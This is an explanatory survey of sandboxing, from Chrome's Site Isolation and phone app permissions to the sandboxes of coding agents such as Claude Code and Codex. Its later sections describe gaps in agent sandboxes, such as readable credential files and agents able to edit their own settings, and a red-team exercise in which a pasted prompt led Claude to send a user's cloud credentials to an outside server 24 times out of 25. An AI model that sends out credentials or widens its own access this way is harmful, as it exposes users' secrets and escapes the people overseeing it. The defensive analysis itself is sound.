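- Before a reply from another site reaches the renderer, Chrome withholds it if it is a web page or a common type of data file. Many servers label files wrongly, so Chrome also inspects the start of the file. Relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of replies, compared with less than 1% under the final design.

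A site is broader than an origin. `https://mail.example.com` and `https://shop.example.com` are different origins but the same site, so they can share a process. Reis and colleagues chose sites over origins because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that changes a page's origin while the page is running.

Google had started the project to defend against compromised renderers, before anyone knew about Spectre. It took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. For the first time, a check separating one website from another ran outside the process an attacker might control.

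The extra processes use more memory. In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without Site Isolation. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one was smaller, and total memory use rose by 9–13%. The increase could be much larger for individual pages. One page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory when it was the only page open. The time until a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25%.

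Reports of ways around the same-origin policy fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after, though these numbers are small. Site Isolation also limited the damage from those two. Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer, because pages have always been able to embed them. Site Isolation also does not stop attacks that read the memory of another process or of the kernel, which Reis and colleagues leave to makers of operating systems and processors.

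Chrome turned on Site Isolation for desktop users in July 2018. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports that the desktop protection first covered Spectre-like attacks, and that Chrome 77 extended it to attacks from fully compromised renderers. On Android, where memory is scarcer, Chrome 77 isolated only sites where users enter passwords. Firefox introduced its own form of site isolation on the desktop in 2021.

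### Permission prompts

A file picker doesn't work for a camera or a location, because the user has nothing to pick. When a script calls the browser function for either one, the browser shows a prompt that names the site and the resource. If the user agrees, the script receives the video or the coordinates; otherwise it receives an error. The browser can save the answer for next time, and the major browsers also let users grant access for a single visit. These browsers offer the camera and location functions only to encrypted pages. A frame from another origin generally also needs the surrounding page to pass on the right to use them.

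A permission belongs to the whole origin, even if only one page needs it. Barth explains that withholding a privilege from some pages of an origin is ineffective, because those pages can usually obtain it through a page that has it. The boundary between sites is firmer with Site Isolation, because the broker checks a renderer's site before honouring a permission. A compromised renderer on one site therefore cannot use the camera access that the user gave to another site.

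A prompt controls access to data but not what happens to it afterwards. Once a script has the user's location, it can send that location to any server, since the same-origin policy allows sending. Prompts also become less effective when people see too many of them. So many sites asked to send notifications that in 2020 Firefox and Chrome began to hide or delay some of those requests.

### WebAssembly

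WebAssembly, which the major browsers have supported since 2017, is a compact instruction format for programs written in languages such as C++ and Rust. Its sandbox works inside a single process. A WebAssembly program, or module, has no instructions for opening a file, contacting a server or changing the page. It can do these things only by calling functions its host supplies, and in a browser the host is the page's JavaScript.

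The module lists the functions it needs, and the page supplies them when it loads the module. The browser checks the module's code before running it. The module's data sits in a separate block of memory, and an attempt to read or write beyond the end of that block stops the program. The module also can't jump to an arbitrary place in the browser's code. If a page gives an image decoder only a block of memory and a function for reporting errors, the decoder can produce a wrong picture but can't send it anywhere.

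How well WebAssembly confines a module depends on which functions the page gives it. If one of those functions can fetch any address, the module can contact any server that the page can. An error in the module can still corrupt the module's own data, and an error in the browser's WebAssembly engine could let the module escape the sandbox. Because a module shares a process with the page, it also needs Site Isolation to defend against Spectre. Firefox has used WebAssembly since 2021 to confine some of its own components, such as its spelling checker.

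### Cookies, frames and extensions

The freedom to send requests allows an attack called cross-site request forgery. A malicious page submits a form to the bank, and the browser, acting as a confused deputy, attaches the bank's cookie. The bank then carries out a transfer that the user never requested. The attack works even though the page cannot read the reply.

At first, websites had to defend themselves. A bank can put a secret value that the attacker's page cannot read in each genuine form, and reject any form submitted without it. The browser can also add a header identifying the origin that caused a request. Later, sites could also label a cookie so that the browser leaves it out of requests started by other sites. In 2020, Chrome began to treat unlabelled cookies this way by default, except when a user follows an ordinary link, so that the user still arrives logged in. Not every browser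 adopted that default, so sites still need their own checks.

Removing cookies does not protect a server that trusts any computer on its local network. The blog Educated Guesswork describes such a server behind a company's firewall, where a page from outside can send it requests through a visitor's browser. In late 2025, Chrome began asking users for permission before letting public websites connect to devices on the local network.

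Frames also make clickjacking possible, in which a malicious page shows a genuine site in a frame and disguises it so that the user unknowingly clicks a real button. Google's developer guide *same origin policy*, on web.dev, recommends a header that sites can use to forbid others to frame them. Reis and colleagues report that Site Isolation made this protection hold even if an attacker took over the framing page's renderer.

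Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and password managers, are largely exempt from the same-origin policy. One with permission for all sites can read and change almost any page the user opens. Extensions also weakened Site Isolation at first. They could add a script to a page and have it request data from other sites, and Chrome could not tell these requests from those of an attacker who had taken over the renderer. Google responded by requiring extensions to make such requests from their own process.

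By 2025, Chrome had also moved nearly all users to Manifest V3, a newer set of rules that prohibits extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, which Google cannot review in advance. Users can also restrict an extension to chosen sites, or to pages where they click its icon. But an extension can still request access to every site, and a user who agrees has to trust its developer and anyone who later gains control of its updates.

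### The sandbox in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still find flaws in renderers. *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes a flaw that let a malicious page run code inside the sandbox. Attackers were using it before Google fixed it in February 2026. To reach the user's files, an attacker would normally need a second flaw, in the broker or the operating system. Google had fixed eight similar flaws in 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026) reports another in November 2026.

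Google is now fixing Chrome flaws in very large batches, including some found with AI. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from 17 November, lists 204 security fixes. Six were for critical flaws, and Google credits two of these to a researcher at Anthropic using the company's Claude model. Arntz (2026) reports in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* that all six were memory errors. The number of fixes depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws exist, so a large number is poor evidence that the sandbox has become weaker.

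The outer boundary has flaws too. On 23 November, Google fixed one that could have let an attacker run code outside the sandbox, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (*「Google Chrome 158」に深刻度最高の脆弱性、セキュリティアップデートが公開*, 2026).

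## How phones confine apps, from 2007

Browsers keep one website's scripts away from another's data, but desktop systems of the mid-2000s had no comparable boundary between installed programs. Each program ran with all the rights of the person who started it. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues point out in *The Android Platform Security Model* (2023) that ransomware on such a system need not break any access rule, because it only rewrites files the user is allowed to change.

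Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened it to other developers' apps a year later. Google announced Android in 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. Neither system had to support older programs, so both could give each app its own limited rights instead of all the user's rights.

### One user account per app

Android runs on the Linux kernel, which inherited user accounts from Unix. Those accounts were meant for people who shared a computer. Each account has a user ID number, which the kernel compares with a file's owner and access settings before opening the file. Android uses the same check to separate apps. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that every app gets its own user ID and runs in its own process. The kernel therefore treats a game and a banking app as two different users, and the game cannot open the banking app's files.

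Apps have user IDs from 10,000 to 19,999. If several people share a device, Android also numbers the people and adds 100,000 times each person's number to the app's ID. An app with the ID 10,057 for the owner, who is person 0, has the ID 1,010,057 for person 10. This lets the same app keep separate data for each person.

Because the kernel does the checking, developers can use any programming language, including machine code. But the boundary surrounds the whole process, so an advertising library inside a weather app has the app's user ID and all its permissions, just as an advertising script has all the authority of the web page that loads it.

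A developer signs each app with a private key, and Android accepts an update only if its signature matches the installed version or the developer has formally transferred signing rights to a new key. Without this check, an attacker could replace a banking app and inherit its files. The signature links an update to the original developer, but it is no evidence that the developer is honest, because developers can create the key's certificate themselves.

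### Rules that apps cannot loosen

User IDs alone left gaps. The owner of a Unix file decides who else may read it, so an app could expose its private data to every other app, and some did. Processes that ran as root, the Unix account with full privileges, were barely confined.

Android closed much of this gap with SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces a central set of rules. The rules block anything they don't explicitly allow, and neither apps nor root processes can change them. Android 5 (2014) applied SELinux to all software outside the kernel, but all third-party apps shared one set of rules, so Android still relied mainly on user IDs to separate them. Since Android 9 (2018), each app built for that version or later runs in its own SELinux sandbox and cannot make its files accessible to everyone.

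An app could still escape through a flaw in the kernel. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59% of the kernel vulnerabilities that apps could reach involved one system call, ioctl, a general-purpose call for controlling devices. Android 6 used SELinux to restrict which ioctl requests apps could make. Android 8 (2017) added a seccomp filter that blocks system calls apps don't need.

An app can also run part of its code with fewer rights. Chrome on Android runs its renderer in an "isolated process", which has no Android permissions and can contact only two system services.

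### Apple's containers, entitlements and review

On an iPhone, all third-party apps run as the same unprivileged Unix user, "mobile", as does most of the system, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. Sandbox rules in the kernel, rather than Unix accounts, separate the apps. These rules belong to the same family as Seatbelt on the Mac. When a user installs an app, iOS creates a home folder, or container, for it in a random location. The rules confine the app's files to this container, and the app has to use a system service to reach anything else.

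Some services also require an entitlement, a named right stored in the app and covered by its digital signature. For example, Apple lists an entitlement that lets people in Japan set the iPhone's side button to open an app's voice assistant. An app cannot add an entitlement to itself, because that would invalidate the signature. Apple's own system programs use entitlements too, so a background service that needs one privileged operation can have an entitlement for it instead of running as root.

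Apple also has more control than Google over who can distribute apps. An iPhone normally runs an app only if its signature traces back to a certificate from Apple, and Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store. Since 2024, people in the European Union have been able to install apps from other stores, though Apple still does a more limited check on those apps.

Unlike a kernel, a reviewer can question why a torch app needs the address book. But the reviewer examines the app only briefly, and its behaviour may change later. iOS makes such changes harder by preventing apps from generating new machine code while they run. The kernel allows only programs with an Apple-only entitlement, such as Safari, to use memory that is both writable and executable. Safari needs this memory to run JavaScript quickly.

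### How an app reads the contacts

Suppose a messaging app on Android wants to find the user's friends. The request goes through these steps:

1. The developer lists READ_CONTACTS, the permission to read the address book, in the app's manifest, a file that comes with the app. An app that has not listed a permission cannot obtain it.
2. The app asks Android to request the permission from the user. Android displays the question itself and saves the answer under the app's user ID.
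3. The app sends a query to the contacts provider, a system component that stores the address book. The query travels through Binder, Android's channel for calls between processes. The kernel's part of Binder tells the provider the caller's user ID.
4. Android checks whether that user ID has READ_CONTACTS. It does so when the app first asks to use the provider, and the provider checks again when it receives the query.
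5. If the app has the permission, the provider returns the contacts. If not, the app receives an error called a security exception.

The app cannot skip the provider and open the contacts file, because the file belongs to a different user ID. It cannot pretend to be another app, because the kernel supplies the ID. Changing its own code doesn't remove the check, which runs in another process. AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of a guide from Android's source code, explains that the side receiving a call has to do the checking because no app's code can be trusted.

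The provider has to check the caller's permission. The provider itself always has permission to read the contacts, so checking its own would make it a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Every service that handles protected data needs this check, and a developer can forget to add it. Android Developers, Google's site for app makers, notes that Google's programming tool warns about services that other apps can call without a permission.

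Apps built before Android 6 have no code for handling a user refusing a permission, and an error might crash them, so Android makes the protected operation fail silently for these apps. Garfinkel had recommended something similar for Janus.

After the provider returns the contacts, Android does not track where the app sends them. The app needs permission to use the internet, but Android grants it at installation without asking the user.

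### Asking at installation

Early versions of Android did not ask the user anything at step 2. Instead, the user saw a list of the permissions an app requested before installing it, and could accept all of them or cancel. The Android Open Source Project's *App security* preserves the original argument for this design, which is that before installation people are already judging the app, have not yet spent time or money on it, and can easily choose another. The designers also worried that frequent prompts would train users to press "OK" without reading, a problem that has since returned with requests to approve AI agents' actions.

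Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether the permission lists worked. In September 2011, they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements in apps. A month later, they watched 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area find and install an app on their own phones. These participants did not know that the study was about permissions.

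In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know permissions existed. The survey showed each respondent three permission warnings, chosen at random from 11, and asked what each allowed an app to do. Only 3% answered all three questions correctly.

The questions were hard because some tested fine distinctions, such as the difference between reading and editing a calendar. The researchers themselves initially got one wrong. They had assumed that the camera permission did not cover the photo library, then discovered that any app could view or edit the library without a permission, so the correct answer was to tick every option.

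Most survey respondents claimed to have rejected at least one app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. The laboratory figure is probably more reliable, despite the small sample, because participants had to support their claims with details. Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was neither a complete failure nor a success. The permission lists did not protect most users by themselves, but an attentive minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews.

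### Asking at the time of use

Android 6 (2015) moved the permission decision from installation to the moment when an app needs the data. Mayrhofer and colleagues attribute the change to evidence that users could not make a good choice at installation. Apple had long used this approach for location, but until iOS 6 (2012) iPhone apps could read the whole address book without asking.

Android's prompts were meant to have users confirm something they already expected. For example, a request for location makes sense after someone presses a button labelled "show me the next ATM". AICP blames a refusal on the app for requesting something the user did not expect. After repeated refusals, Android rejects further requests without showing them.

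Not every permission works this way. Android grants low-risk permissions automatically and reserves some powerful ones for its own components or for apps the phone's maker installed. The user has to open the settings to switch on some other risky permissions, such as reading all notifications or installing apps. Android also groups related permissions to reduce the number of prompts. Once a user has granted an app one permission in a group, the app can receive another from that group without a new prompt.

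Prompting at first use is also limited because the user answers once, in one situation, and the app may use the permission later in a very different one. Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) studied this difference in *Android Permissions Remystified*. For a week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each use of a permission and occasionally took a screenshot when an app accessed protected data. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have blocked it.

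At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one access, and overall they wanted to block more than a third, usually because the app did not seem to need the data or because the data was too private. About three-quarters of all recorded accesses happened when the user had no visible sign that the app was running.

The phones recorded 27 million uses of permissions, or roughly 107,000 per person per day. No one could answer that many prompts. The figures for refusals are less certain, because people judged a few screenshots after the fact, without the risk that a refusal would break a feature they wanted.

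*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) followed this up with a field study of 131 people. It proposed that the phone should allow requests it recognised as appropriate, refuse inappropriate ones and ask the user only when unsure. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, on users' earlier decisions and behaviour. It predicted their choices correctly 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as a system that asks only on first use. But users may agree to something harmful, and a classifier that correctly predicts their choices would allow it too.

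Android adopted simpler rules instead. Since Android 10 (2019), users have been able to let an app access their location only while they are using it. Android counts an app as in use if it is on the screen or displays a permanent notification about what it is doing. This rule is cruder than a classifier, but it addresses invisible accesses directly, and users can understand it.

### Pickers and expiry

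Android 11 (2020) let users grant an app one-time access to the location, camera or microphone. It also introduced automatic expiry, which withdraws sensitive permissions from an app that the user has not opened for several months. In December 2021, Google began extending expiry to phones running versions as old as Android 6. Expiry helps because, as AICP mentions, few users ever return to the settings to reconsider a permission. But it does not withdraw unneeded permissions from an app that the user opens every week.

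A picker can remove the need for a lasting permission. As with file uploads in Chromium, the system shows the user a list and gives the app only the chosen item. The app needs no general access to the user's files, and the user does not have to interpret a warning. Android has had a picker for documents since 2013 and one for photos since 2022.

Phones took longer to limit apps' access to contacts. Walker (2026) acknowledges in *Contact Picker* that Android's READ_CONTACTS permission often gave apps more data than they needed. An app that needed one phone number received the entire address book, including home addresses. In 2024, Apple began letting iPhone users share selected contacts with an app, and Android 17 (2026) introduced a picker that can also limit which details of each contact the app receives.

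According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker*, an app specifies the contact details it wants, such as phone numbers, and the user selects the people. Android saves the selection under the app's user ID and gives the app a special address through which it can read only those details. This resembles the capability Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler.

Android deletes the saved selection after about a day, but the app can keep its own copy, and Google advises developers to save the data immediately. The picker limits how much an app learns, and the short lifetime mainly prevents the app from getting updates later.

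Contact pickers protect few people if apps can still request the whole address book. *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026) reports that Google's app store will restrict READ_CONTACTS from 27 January 2027. Apps built for Android 17 or later may then request it only if the picker cannot support their main purpose. The rule relies on Google's store review rather than the kernel, so it does not cover apps from elsewhere. Location access is becoming narrower too. Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* describes a new button that shares the user's location for one action, such as finding a nearby café.

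| Android version | Change | What the app can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2008) | Acceptance at installation | Everything on its list, until the user removes the app |
| 6 (2015) | Question at the time of use | A group of permissions, until the user withdraws it |
| 10 (2019) | "Only while using the app" | The location, but not in the background |
| 11 (2020) | One-time grants and expiry | Access for one occasion, or until months pass without use |
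| 13 (2022) | Photo picker | The photos and videos that the user selects |
| 17 (2026) | Contact picker | Chosen details of chosen contacts |

### Data without the permission

All these changes assume that an app cannot obtain protected data without the corresponding permission. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption by running hundreds of thousands of apps on a version of Android that recorded what the apps did and what they sent over the network. If an app transmitted protected data without the required permission, the researchers reverse-engineered the app to find out how it had obtained the data.

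They found two kinds of leak. In one, the system protected information in one place but left it available in another. In the other, an app with a permission passed data to an app without it, which is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem. Hundreds of popular apps and third-party code libraries were using such leaks to obtain the user's location or identifiers unique to the phone.

Developers often add libraries without studying their code, so a single library can bring the same behaviour into many apps without their developers knowing. The researchers probably missed some leaks, because they could detect one only if it happened during the test and the app sent the data in a form they could recognise.

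Reardon and colleagues reported the problems to Google, which paid them a reward. Android 10, released that year, stopped ordinary apps from reading permanent device identifiers and limited their access to shared storage. An app can still use its own folders freely but cannot directly access places such as the camera's photo folder. Apps can also recognise a phone by combining harmless-looking details about it. To limit this, Apple has required developers since May 2024 to state an approved reason for using certain system functions that reveal such details. Apple can check these reasons in review, but it relies on developers to tell the truth.

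## From approval prompts to operating-system sandboxes in coding agents, 2023 to 2026

Developers of phone operating systems have spent more than fifteen years narrowing what an app gets when a user taps "allow", but coding agents started from the older desktop model, in which a program has all the rights of the person who runs it. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became popular in the spring of 2023, showed each command and waited for the user to type "y" before running it. Users could also approve a batch of commands in advance or turn the prompts off.

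Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, began with much the same design. It could read files without asking but needed the user's approval to write to a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic calls this the simplest possible defence. It seemed reasonable because the typical user was a developer, who could understand shell commands and already installed packages written by strangers several times a week.

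A prompt does mediate the action, but the protection is only as good as the attention of the person answering.

### Approval fatigue

Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs that users were paying less attention to approval prompts. Users approved about 93% of them, and the more prompts they saw, the less carefully they considered each one. The company calls this approval fatigue. By August 2026, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

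A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

An experiment provides firmer evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

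The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Real users might do better, but they would have to do several times better for approval prompts to count as a reliable check. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

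OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One configuration file pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approval prompts.

Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. The experienced users seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent had gone off track. Monitoring this way also takes skill and attention, and it becomes harder as agents write longer commands or work in teams. An interruption may also come too late, since it can't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

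### The Claude Code sandbox

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands. The user decides in advance which folders and servers commands can reach, and commands that stay within those limits can run without a prompt. In its current form, which Anthropic documents in detail, the sandbox works like this:

1. The user turns the sandbox on and chooses whether sandboxed commands run automatically or still need approval. Rules that forbid a particular command apply either way.
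2. The model requests a command, such as `npm test`. Claude Code starts it inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. On a Mac this is Seatbelt. On Linux it is bubblewrap, a small program that builds a sandbox out of namespaces.
3. The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. The kernel refuses writes anywhere else.
4. The command has no direct route to the network. It can only connect to an egress proxy, which Claude Code runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested host name with an allowlist, which is empty at first. In the ordinary approval mode, a connection to a new host waits while the user decides.
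5. Every process that the command starts has the same limits, so a test script can't escape them by launching another program.
6. If the sandbox blocks something, the model sees the error and may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. That request goes through the usual approval process, unless the user or an administrator has turned such retries off.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures convenience, not security, because a sandbox that allowed everything would have removed every prompt. Security depends on what the sandbox allows. Fewer prompts may still help indirectly, because users can pay more attention to those that remain.

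Some ordinary tools, including Docker, which runs containers, don't work inside the sandbox. Most database clients ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. Users can list such commands as exceptions, which then run with all the user's rights. Anthropic warns that a broad exception covers everything the tool can do, and that an exception for a script in the project folder lets the agent rewrite the script before running it.

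### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI's Codex uses the same parts, but its sandbox is on by default, whereas Claude Code's is off until someone enables it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask before going further.

In the default mode for local work, "workspace-write", Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine commands without asking, but the commands have no network access. As in Claude Code, any program that a command starts, such as a package manager or test runner, inherits the limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the mechanisms as Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and a separate sandbox on Windows. Claude Code has no native Windows sandbox, but it can use the Linux one through Windows Subsystem for Linux.

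Codex also makes some folders inside the project read-only, including `.git`, which holds the version history. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can run programs or change settings, so its sandboxed commands can commit changes, whereas commits in Codex need approval.

Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables an egress proxy, which is off by default. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the hosts on an allowlist. Internally, OpenAI uses administrator settings to require the sandbox and control its network access (OpenAI, 2026). These settings let Codex contact expected hosts without approval, block certain others, such as a public text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

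The two products also respond differently when they cannot enforce the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing, although users can set it to exit instead. Codex refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the user's chosen profile, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Refusing is closer to the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, though it frustrates users whose systems lack the necessary support.

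Codex's cloud version divides a task into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and any passwords or keys the user has supplied, for example to install packages. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows network access.

Built-in sandboxes have since become standard in the main coding agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, lists GitHub's Copilot, the code editor Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as having them.

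### The failing test under both sandboxes

The agent trying to fix a failing test attempted five actions, two of them out of scope. Suppose Claude Code is in Manual mode, where the user answers approval prompts, and its sandbox is on and set to run commands automatically. Suppose also that Codex is using its default settings.

| Action | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | Allows it | Allows it |
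| Write a corrected version in the project folder | Allows a shell command to do it, but asks before using the built-in editing tool | Allows it |
| Download a package that the project needs | Asks the first time a command contacts the package source | Asks, because the network is off |
| Read a private key in the home folder | Allows a shell command to do it, but asks before using the built-in reading tool | Allows it |
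| Contact an unknown server | Asks, or refuses if the user has set a strict allowlist | Asks, because the network is off |

The Claude Code and Codex sandboxes both let the agent fix code, but to install a package, the user has to approve more than the task requires. In Claude Code, approval applies to a whole host, so approving the package's source makes every package there available. In Codex, an approved command may run outside the sandbox, along with any installation script in the package.

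By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, and Anthropic acknowledges that this includes files of credentials, such as passwords and private keys. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Codex's defaults likewise restrict writing and network access but leave limits on reading to the user. A broad default is convenient because commands need to read programs and libraries from many parts of the disk, but most commands don't need to read the home folder.

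Users of either product can close this gap. Claude Code has a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading user files outside the working folders, and users can also deny access to particular paths. Codex has profiles, which OpenAI marks as beta, that can deny access to everything except the project and a minimal set of system files.

Even a perfect network rule would not keep the key entirely on the laptop. If a command prints the key, the runtime sends the output to the model as a tool result, and the model runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic notes that isolation does not change what Claude Code sends to the model. The only way to prevent this is to stop the agent from reading the key.

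If a task needs a credential, Claude Code can hide its value by giving the command a placeholder, which the egress proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved hosts. The user must configure this for each credential, and the proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the replacement.

The cloud version of Claude Code does something similar for code stored on GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the agent's action, for example by confirming that it is sending changes to the right branch (a separate line of work in the project's history), before attaching the user's real GitHub credential.

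### Why file and network limits need each other

In the example, the network limit is all that prevents a command from sending the private key to a stranger.

The network limit, in turn, depends on the file rules. Computers run some files automatically, such as the script that sets up each new terminal window. If a confined program could change such a file, it could add commands that would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. An agent's settings pose a similar risk, because a program that can edit them might grant itself more permissions.

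For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain files even inside the project folder, including its own settings, shell start-up files and scripts that the version-control system runs automatically. No allow rule can exempt these files, but a user can turn off all the file limits at once. Anthropic recommends doing this only for work the user trusts not to expand its own access.

The protection against automatic scripts is incomplete, because a coding agent writes code that someone will run, often outside the sandbox. For this reason, OpenAI tells users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic encourage users to review changes before accepting them. Anthropic's network filter is also incomplete. By default, its proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic,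 so Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the allowed list. Data can also leave through an allowed host.

### What runs outside the command sandbox

A user of either sandbox could easily assume that it covers the whole agent and not only shell commands.

In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules rather than the sandbox's rules. A sandbox rule that hides a file from commands does not hide it from the reading tool, and the proxy's allowlist does not limit the web tool. MCP servers on the user's computer run with all the user's rights, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as after every edit. When Claude controls the screen to operate other apps, it uses the real desktop, with a prompt for each app.

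Codex's permission profile does not cover MCP servers, connections to online services, tools that operate a browser or the desktop, or approved requests to leave the sandbox.

Running more of the agent inside a sandbox closes some of these gaps. Anthropic publishes the software behind its sandbox, and users can run the entire Claude Code process inside it, including its tools, hooks and MCP servers. This outer sandbox must allow access to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, and write access to some of Claude Code's own folders. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of confining an MCP server with Codex's sandbox command. Anthropic does not consider its command sandbox sufficient by itself for an agent that works entirely unattended.

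### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The boundaries that can enclose a whole agent differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on.

A process sandbox like the one in Claude Code or Codex uses the host's kernel and most of the host's files. A container has its own file tree, usually with its own copies of system programs, but it also uses the host's kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel could escape from either.

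gVisor, which Google released in 2018, reduces this risk. It is a program that stands between a container and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. It passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach a flaw there. The cost is that programs making many system calls run more slowly.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in another connection to the host, to get out.

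| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost | What security software on the host can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel and most files | Very low | Each command, as an ordinary process |
| Container | Kernel | Low | The container's processes |
| Container with gVisor | Kernel, through a limited set of calls | Low, but system calls are slower | Mostly gVisor's own processes |
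| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and any shared folders | Highest, because a second system has to start | One process with hidden contents |

Anthropic uses three of these designs for three products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after the session. The user's computer is not at risk, but the agent can't work on the files there. Anthropic instead has to protect its own systems and keep customers' containers isolated from each other.

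Claude Code has to work on the user's own files, so Anthropic chose the lighter process sandbox and relies on developers to judge requests for exceptions. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect someone without programming experience to judge a complicated shell command.

On the host, Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can make a folder read-only, allow full access, or allow changes but no deletions. The agent can still damage files in a folder it is allowed to change.

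In Cowork's first version, the agent loop and the code it executed both ran inside a virtual machine. No process outside could grant an exception, so neither a tired user nor an injected prompt could obtain one. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It reports little loss of security, because the virtual machine still confines the code.

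Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which ones to allow, as they would with other software that staff install.

Strong isolation also hides the agent from a company's security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but Cowork appears in this software as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading logs afterwards is not live monitoring.

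Security software that detects a command may not show why the agent ran it. OpenAI combines its security alerts with Codex's logs, which record the user's request, the approvals and the results of each tool call. An AI system uses both to help the company's security team distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from incidents that need attention.

### When the user brings the attack

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

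The 24 out of 25 result comes from one well-crafted prompt and does not measure how often such attacks succeed in general. But the exercise exposed a weakness that better detection may not remove. Anthropic's defences in the model and its classifiers are meant to detect actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

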